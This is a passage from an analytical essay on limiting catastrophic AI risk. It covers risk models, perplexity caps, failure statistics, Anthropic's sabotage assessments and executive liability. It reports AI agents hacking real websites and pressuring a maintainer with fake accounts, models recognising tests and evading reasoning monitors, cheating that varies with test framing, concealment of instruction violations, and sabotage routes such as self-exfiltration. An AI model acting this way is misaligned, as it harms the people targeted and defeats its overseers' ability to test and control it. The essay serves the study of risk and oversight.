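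The people who write the limit also have to decide which harms count toward it. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months for convenience, but warn that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A rule that covers only deaths within a year of the model's release could therefore miss most of the harm it is meant to prevent. The limit also needs a rule about causes, so that it excludes attacks that did not need the model's help, such as one where the attacker used it only to correct the spelling in his notes.

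### What published risk models have achieved

Researchers have made the most progress with cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others (2025) that starts with representative attacks, divides each into a sequence of events, and estimates how likely and how harmful they would be without AI. It then uses AI models' test scores to estimate how much AI would change each number, and combines the results statistically. A companion study by Barrett and others applied the method to nine models of cyber risk.

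One simple chain of this kind covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Criminals can use AI to collect employees' email addresses and to write malware and convincing messages. They then need less time and skill, so they can attack more businesses and succeed more often. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would miss the extra attacks.

Rodriguez and others (2025) look for the most expensive steps in an attack and estimate how much AI reduces their cost. Wisakanto and others (2025) adapt methods from nuclear and aerospace safety to trace harms forward from a model's abilities and backward from possible disasters. They also consider how harm can build up or spread through society.

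The main achievement of this work is to let critics dispute individual estimates. When a company calls a risk "low", a reader who disagrees has to dispute the whole judgement. With a published chain of estimates, a police officer might say that the estimated number of ransomware groups is too small, and the analyst can change that number and see how much the result changes.

The estimates still rely heavily on expert opinion. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts might be asked which task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a company in the S&P 500. A benchmark built from such tasks would be directly connected to harm. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could give each stage of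 an attack to a different group of experts, which would make it harder for anyone to bias the total towards a convenient figure.

Biological attacks are harder to model because so few have occurred that analysts have little to compare their estimates with. A test with novices can help estimate one step in the chain, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities if they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than real users would have.

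Ziosi and colleagues judged in April 2026 that risk modelling for frontier AI was still at an early stage compared with other dangerous industries, and warned that a single number can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. Banks' models of one-in-a-thousand-year losses had the same problem. It therefore seems reasonable to use AI risk models to choose tests and compare safeguards, but not yet to let a release depend on whether an estimate falls just above or below a limit.

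### Who may accept a risk for other people?

A bank's board can choose its own risk appetite mainly because the bank's capital absorbs losses first. Regulators still set a minimum for that capital because a bank's failure can harm the public. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, who may never have used its products or agreed to the risk.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set a limit on catastrophic AI risk, and Campos and colleagues want them to do it through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the maximum rate of catastrophic aircraft failures, and Boeing has to meet it. Only a government can cap the total risk from the whole AI industry and make every developer in its territory stay within an assigned share.

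Governments have weaknesses too. A regulator would need enough expertise to check the developers' estimates, and might have to make its own. It may also be lenient with developers if the government wants them to beat another country's. Even a democratic decision by the US government would represent only about 4% of the people at risk, because a pandemic or a cyberattack can cross any border. A nuclear regulator has much less of this problem, since most of the people near a plant can vote in the country that licensed it.

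Companies can act sooner than regulators, and they understand their models better than anyone else. Until regulators set a figure, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the standards of other industries. Publishing a figure would at least reveal a choice that the company is already making. But the company gets most of the revenue from a release and bears little of the harm, so it has a reason to choose a high limit. Even if five developers each chose a reasonable limit, their combined risk could be too high.

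With a joint standard, a careful developer would not have to worry that a competitor was working to a looser one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and few have chosen a probability. But developers who write a standard together share an interest in keeping it lenient, and they cannot bind a company that stays out. Banking avoids part of this problem because supervisors agree on the Basel standards and national authorities enforce them.

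The best arrangement would probably follow the distinction banks make between risk capacity and risk appetite. Governments would set a ceiling on the risk of each size of catastrophe, preferably the same one in every country with a frontier developer. That ceiling would be the developer's risk capacity, and each company could choose a lower appetite for itself. Engineers inside and outside the companies could agree on how to estimate the risk, which is a technical question, without also deciding how much of it the public should bear.

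### How much should the benefits count?

Regulators sometimes allow more risk from an activity that does more good. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

This would not work well for AI. If a model helps scientists cure a disease, its developer may earn only a small part of what the cure is worth. The same developer may earn a great deal from a product that does little good. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous activities with very uncertain effects.

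Refusing to release a model this month usually delays its benefits rather than cancelling them, so a comparison of risks and benefits should usually count only the benefits lost during the delay. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a six-month delay would let the developer halve a one-time extinction risk of 2 in 10,000. During the delay, 5,000 people would die whom the model would have saved, but with eight billion people alive, the lower extinction risk would prevent 800,000 deaths on average. If the extinction risk were instead 2 in 100 million, the delay would prevent only 80 deaths on average and would be a bad choice on these figures alone. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the extinction risk, which is the hardest of these figures to estimate.

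Adding up lives also leaves out who gains and who loses. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. A global limit on AI risk could similarly include a separate maximum for each country or group, so that a developer could not justify a large risk to people in one place with benefits to people elsewhere.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

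In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't require an estimate of harm. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so a lower figure means better predictions.

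OpenAI published the logarithm of this figure for its models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms per token (a word or part of a word), as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

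Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on November 30 with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

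In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman did say that the limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A limit that can rise may still be useful if someone other than the company that wants to cross it decides when the safeguards are good enough. A shared rule would have to stop a company from raising a limit it is already breaching, as JPMorgan did with its value-at-risk limit.

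Perplexity is more practical than a risk estimate because a developer can calculate it from a model and a set of text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They still think a developer could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They also list difficulties that Pachocki himself raised, including that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

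Perplexity's biggest weakness is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. He added that different companies' figures are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

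Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. More reliance on reinforcement learning could make things worse, since it has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then improve their models quickly once the limit rose.

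Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity might slow AI progress. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, such a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it is, especially if developers who could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into reinforcement learning.

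Larsen and colleagues concluded that the proposal would do some good but less than other ways of slowing development, and that perplexity could be one of several measures in a better system. It would help control how fast models improve, which is different from how much risk they carry. To derive a perplexity limit from a risk limit, someone would have to estimate what a model at 0.70 could do, how many people would misuse it and how much harm would follow. OpenAI has published the first number in that chain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

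## Can the chance of a misalignment catastrophe be estimated?

So far, developers can measure only how often a model misbehaves in fairly ordinary situations, and a misalignment catastrophe would probably begin in a situation that nobody has tested. The risk ought still to be easier to measure than that of biological attacks, because the danger comes from the AI system itself, which its developer can run as often as it likes. The risk model for biological attacks in the previous section started from a guess at how many people would attempt one.

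### How much a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that a model does something seriously harmful on any one task. Its developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no harm in any. The chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the largest plausible *p* to be the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the largest plausible *p* is about 3/*n*.

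Under the statistical rule of three, a developer that runs 3,000 tests without serious harm can be fairly confident that the chance of such harm is below 1 in 1,000 per task. To be equally confident that the chance is below 1 in a million, it needs about three million tests without serious harm, or about 4.7 million if one test results in harm.

A large developer can run three million short tests because it can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But the bound applies to a single task, and a popular model might do a billion tasks a year. At a rate of 1 harmful act per million tasks, that would be 1,000 harmful acts a year. To show that the chance of one or more harmful acts in the year is at most 5%, the developer would need 60 billion tests without a harmful act, or 60 times the number of tasks the model would do that year.

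Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result for ordinary software, particularly programs that control aircraft and nuclear plants, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is about 50%. Nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

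Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the programmers' methods, the record of similar programs, and the use of several separately written versions at once. All of it helps, but they didn't think it could make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. Separately written programs, for example, tend to fail on the same inputs because programmers find the same things difficult. The software might still be reliable enough, but they argued that nobody could show that it was, and that engineers should therefore avoid designs that depend on such reliability.

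### Why the rule breaks down for AI

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer only if it had access to the computers that train its successor, which happens in one task in 10 million. Three million tests drawn at random from ordinary work would have about a one in four chance of including that situation at least once. The developer can create the situation on purpose, but would then be testing the model in an imitation of it.

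Anthropic's August Risk Report treats "context-dependent" misalignment as less dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere. Mowshowitz objects that the context could be one where the model is confident nobody is testing it or has a great deal to gain, so the misbehaviour would come at the worst time.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Three million tests of one model provide only one observation of the training process that produced it. If a developer has trained 20 models in roughly the same way and none has had a dangerous hidden goal, the rule puts the chance that the next one will have such a goal at up to 15%, assuming someone would have noticed such a goal in the earlier models.

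Anthropic argues that if earlier models had been pursuing hidden goals, it would expect to have seen warning signs after release, and it saw none. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable than the previous one.

Copies of a model can also fail together. If a million people each have a 1 in a million chance of committing fraud this year, there will probably be about one fraud. If a million copies of a model share a flaw that some event triggers, all of them may misbehave on the same day. The average number of failures per year could be the same in both cases, but only the second could be a catastrophe.

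A developer might overcome some of this difficulty by testing each model for years, as aircraft makers do with their planes, but developers replace their models every few months. According to Mowshowitz, before Anthropic first uses a new model internally, most or all of its evidence about the model comes from versions saved earlier in training.

Finally, an estimated failure rate can include only the failures that somebody notices. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. If those were the only ones, the rate was about 1 in 47,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 228,000. Before the review, Anthropic would have counted all three runs as clean. In a letter published by his office, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic which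 models, tests and dates the review covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. The letter complains that Anthropic had not fully answered these questions. Without the answers, people outside the company can't tell which models, tests and dates the rate of 1 in 47,000 applies to.

### Tests that a model recognises

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Repeating the tests would not have shown inspectors how much the cars polluted on the road. A language model could also behave differently during tests, without anyone programming it to, because test scenarios often look artificial and a model that has read a lot about AI testing may recognise one.

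Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Then only 30,000 of three million failure-free tests are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound. Developers don't know what percentage a model recognises. They can count how often its written reasoning mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

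The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence on this question in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During one of its cybersecurity tests that July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario many times. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned more often that the scenario was a test.

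The newer models may be better behaved, or they may just be better at spotting tests, and the attack rate alone can't show which. The result for Mythos 5 is worrying for a different reason. If it had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, the warning should have made a difference, unless it didn't believe the warning.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety document published with the model) raises the same difficulty. Mowshowitz's November 2026 review quotes OpenAI as finding more signs than before that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is slightly worse news if the newer model recognised more often that it was being tested.

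An experiment in Anthropic's August report measured the effect more directly. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it a coding exercise called ImpossibleCode. According to Mowshowitz, the retrained model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, while the original version's rate hardly changed. The retrained model's reasoning often included the point that the test rewarded not cheating. The researchers deliberately made this model untrustworthy, so the experiment doesn't show that released models behave this way. But it shows that a model can learn to behave better in a test without anyone training it to recognise tests.

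Anthropic thinks test awareness is a manageable problem. Its assessment of Mythos Preview drew heavily on records of real work inside the company, where there was no artificial scenario to recognise. It also adjusted the model's internal processing to make test scenarios seem more realistic, and this did not increase the kinds of behaviour it was worried about. Real work is the better evidence, although it includes few chances to do something catastrophic. Mowshowitz replies that test awareness matters most if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is what the tests are meant to detect. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its standard for sabotage risk, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

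### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Testers can learn something about events they have never seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies the statistical theory engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a safe answer may still have some small probability of getting a dangerous one. For a given request, researchers can calculate or estimate that probability even if it is far too small for the dangerous answer to appear in testing. Jones and colleagues did this for many requests and measured how the highest probability rose as they included more requests. If the pattern is regular, they can use it to predict the highest probability among the much larger number of requests the model will get after release.

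Here is a made-up example in which every tenfold increase in requests takes the square root of the highest probability:

| Number of requests | Highest chance of a dangerous answer to any one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The model looks safe after 1,000 requests, but the forecast is that at least one user in a million will write a request that gets a dangerous answer about a third of the times it is sent.

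Jones and colleagues' forecasts held up for as many as 1,000 times more requests than they had tested, for behaviours including giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing to seek power. This improves on the rule of three, which gives no information about events beyond the size of the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated even smaller probabilities, down to 1 in a billion, but only for single words from very small models.

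Both methods require the researchers to specify the bad behaviour in advance and to draw their test requests from the same population as later requests. Unlike a river, a model may recognise that it is being measured and behave differently, in which case even the measured part of the table is wrong. And a catastrophe would usually take a long series of actions rather than a dangerous answer to one request.

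Some misbehaviour is common enough to count. Mythos Preview sometimes ignored its instructions to get round technical obstacles. Anthropic found that it was dishonest about this, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million responses. This is one of the few measured rates in any developer's assessment of misalignment, and it covers only what automated monitors detected.

### How Anthropic gets to "very low"

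Anthropic's sabotage assessments are the most detailed public attempts to judge the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) is a pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4. Assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and later models followed in 2026.

"Sabotage" in these documents means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In February 2026 Anthropic described eight ways this could happen. For each, it considered how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be, then rated each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak. Four of the eight were:

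| Form of sabotage | What it would take | Evidence that the model has no inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor safety research on purpose | Simple actions, very often | Strong | Weak |
| Corrupting a few key experiments | Difficult actions, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Difficult actions, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Difficult actions, fairly often | Moderate | Weak |

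Frequency matters because a developer needs to catch a model only a few times to become suspicious of everything it does. If monitors caught one attempt in 20, to use an invented figure, a plan that needed 100 attempts would have a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, whereas a single attempt would have a 95% chance. The pilot similarly found strong reassurance against harms that need long, reliable and undetected effort, and less against a single harmful act. As of February, Anthropic had tested parts of its automatic monitoring but not the whole system.

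The April assessment of Mythos Preview separates the chance that the model attempts sabotage from the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic had found no sign of hidden goals, which could mean that the model had none, that it had hidden them on purpose, or that the tests had not brought them out. The company thought deliberate concealment unlikely, because in other tests the model was not good enough at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. It could not fully rule out that the tests had missed something. Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the forms of sabotage the company had examined.

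It is hard to see how these parts add up to the overall rating of "very low". In February, Anthropic rated three of its reasons for reassurance as strong. In April, when it looked at six forms of sabotage, it rated none of its reasons as strong.

If moderate confidence means 90%, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is inclined to sabotage. If "very low" risk means 1 in 10,000, a model with that inclination can have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance may be that low, because the attempt would have to escape notice, do lasting damage and go uncorrected for years. But Anthropic published no estimate for those steps, and it rated monitoring as weak or moderate.

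Anthropic did publish a number for the size of the harm, giving priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. It did not state the starting chance, so a reader can't convert "by half" into a probability. An increase of half would add five percentage points to a 10% chance, but only 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% chance.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are poor at acting in secret. Anthropic acknowledged in August that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) shows how to allow for the possibility that an argument is flawed. The method takes the chance of disaster if the argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed, weights each by the probability of that case, and adds them. For example, if the risk is 1 in 100,000 when the argument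 is sound and 1 in 100 when it is flawed, a 5% chance of a flaw makes the total risk about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. For very small risks, checking the argument is often more useful than refining the estimate.

Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the August report, in which Anthropic judged that its safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe even from widespread, unknown misalignment. He argues that such a misalignment would have escaped every check so far, so there is little reason to expect the remaining safeguards to work normally. He also doubts that a list of eight dangers can represent the rest, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He still thought a near-term catastrophe was unlikely, but the report's arguments were weaker than he had expected and left him a little less confident.

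Outside reviews also differed on whether the evidence supported the ratings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument in the February chapter on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, which was also that the risk was "very low". That conclusion may still be right, but a risk limit needs an argument that outsiders can check.

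Anthropic's label for alignment risk has changed. On June 25, 2026, the company corrected a system card that had described the risk as "low" when it should have said "very low". By August it had raised its rating to "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept that rating in September.

These assessments will probably get harder. Many of the reassurances in February were based on what Opus 4.6 could not do, and each new model can do more. Anthropic also anticipates in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment. It wants the assessment to then cover whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

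### Risk models and expert forecasts

Instead of starting with tests, an analyst can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, as researchers have done for misuse. The best-known example for misalignment is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He considered a catastrophe before 2070 in which AI systems take power from humanity, permanently and against its wishes:

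| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

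Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates together gives about 5%. Small changes to the estimates change this result substantially. Raising each by 10 percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%, while lowering each by 10 points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

Reviewers who worked through the same steps disagreed far more than that. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put it at more than 77%. Several others gave estimates between 0.4% and 65%. The model was still useful because readers could see which steps the reviewers disagreed about. But no limit on risk could rely on this method when thoughtful people using it reach answers that differ by a factor of nearly four million.

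Larger surveys show less extreme disagreement, partly because a median hides it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months discussing one another's estimates. Some prominent individuals have also given figures.

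| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Other researchers in the same survey | The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
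| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
| Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher, April 2023 | AI takes over from humans | 22% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10% to 20% |
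| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

Some of the differences come from the definitions. Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, more than twice his figure for a takeover. But definitions don't explain all the differences. In the 2023 survey, the second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected what came to mind.

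Nobody can check these forecasters' record on human extinction, only on easier questions. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the lower figures in the table somewhat less, although someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. Several of the estimates are also three or four years old, which is a long time in this field. Ziosi and colleagues note that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus.

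Even an excellent forecast of this kind would be hard for a developer to use, because the figures cover all AI systems over decades, while a release decision covers one model for a few months.

### The argument over false precision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, argued against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). People can normally justify a probability by counting similar past events, deducing it from a well-tested theory, or pointing to a forecaster's good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for human extinction by AI. A figure such as 5% is then a guess that looks more authoritative than it is, and governments may act on it as if it were a measurement.

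People who worry about false precision often cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, equivalent to one expected loss in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

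But Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was also a judgement, and it was close to the actual rate. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have shown which estimate was right, because by the rule of three they were compatible with any risk up to 1 in 8. It might have helped if somebody had compared the two estimates and asked why they differed by a factor of 1,000, a difference nobody would have seen if both groups had written "low".

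Three MIRI researchers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, draw this conclusion for AI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five developers' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025, and none contained a process for producing probabilities. They want developers to estimate their chance of failing to foresee, detect or control a dangerous ability, and the risk left after all safeguards. Their advice is to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess", and then revise it.

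Collman and colleagues' best example is an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. They reply that a developer could reasonably leave out a danger if it had grounds to think the risk was below some percentage, but that not understanding the danger doesn't provide those grounds. They also point out that listing known dangers is different from estimating the total risk. A defender who covers 99% of the ways into a computer system may still lose almost every time, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

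Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, and they expect honest figures to show that developers should stop. A developer that disagrees might suspect that critics want a number mainly to attack it. Collman and colleagues more or less accept this, since much of their reason for wanting figures is that people would dispute them.

Developers are a long way from doing this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study of twelve companies, suggests one reason. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, but methods for analysing AI risk are still in development.

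A range of estimates, with reasons given, would meet much of what both sides want. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments basing policy on a single number, and Collman and colleagues want developers to show how uncertain they are. Developers already make an implicit judgement about the likelihood of catastrophe each time they release a model. In August, Anthropic wrote that its staff had not agreed on how likely catastrophic harm from automated research was. It could publish the spread of their estimates. If one senior researcher would say 1 in 50 and another 1 in 50,000, the board should know that before it accepts a description of the risk as "low".

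If a company treats a low estimate of this risk as permission to release a model, its staff have a reason to produce one. The company should be able to delay a release because the estimate is high, but it shouldn't approve a release just because the estimate is low.

### What a developer can put a bound on today

| Quantity | What the data can support | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model misbehaves in a defined way in ordinary use | A bound of around 1 in a million, from counting | Misbehaviour that nobody detects |
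| How often a defined, rare answer will appear after release | A forecast for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the tests | Different users, or a model that recognises tests |
| How much planted sabotage the monitors catch | If they catch 95 of 100 attempts, a rate between 89% and 98% | Kinds of sabotage that the testers did not plant |
| Whether a model can carry out a particular difficult attack | Good evidence that it can't, if it fails with expert help and plenty of time | Deliberate underperformance, or the next model |
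| Whether a model has a dangerous goal that it hides | Judgement | The same flaw may affect every piece of evidence |
| The chance that misalignment causes a global catastrophe | Judgement, with a range that covers several orders of magnitude | Any of the above, and whatever nobody has thought of |

A developer could set limits on the first four quantities now and let an outsider check them. Meeting all four limits would make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can yet calculate by how much, because that depends on the last two quantities. Progress on the fifth would help most. If researchers could reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to infer those goals from behaviour that the model might change when observed. Anthropic already uses early methods of this kind, but only as supporting evidence. Its case for low risk still depends mainly on how its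 models behave and what they can't yet do.

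## Could an executive be held to such a limit?

An executive could answer for limits that a developer can measure, such as the share of its AI agents' work that it monitors. But no regulator could prove that an executive had let the yearly chance of a global catastrophe rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Even for measurable limits, there are good reasons to doubt that a regime designed for bankers would work on AI company executives.

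### Penalties that come too late

A fine would mean little after a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and it would do little to deter an executive beforehand. Suppose a chief executive expects to gain $50 million by releasing a model on time and believes the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the penalty is everything she owns, say $200 million, its expected cost to her is $20,000. She presumably cares about the deaths too, but the penalty gives her almost no further reason to delay the release.

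The law can penalize conduct that comes before the harm and is more common. Suppose the same executive would lose $5 million for hiding a model's escape from its test environment, and inspectors would discover half of such cases. Her expected loss from hiding an escape is then $2.5 million. This penalty is one-fortieth the size of the one in the earlier example, but her expected loss is 125 times as large. The UK regime already works this way, since a case can succeed even if nobody lost money.

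Near misses are common enough for this purpose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers.

If near misses are themselves offences, staff will stop looking for them. Under a sensible rule in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could likewise punish an executive for concealing an escape or carrying on as if nothing had happened, but not for the escape itself. False statements would be the easiest to prove, because an investigator would only have to compare what the executive signed with the company's records.

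### What would a careful developer have done?

The UK's reasonable steps test would be hard to apply to AI. Researchers still disagree about how to check a model for hidden goals, so an executive accused of neglect could probably find a respected expert to defend almost any choice.

American courts have faced this difficulty in other industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio to receive storm warnings. Most tugboats had no radio, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A developer could likewise lose a case for omitting a cheap and effective precaution, even if its competitors omitted it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,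 can therefore carry legal weight.

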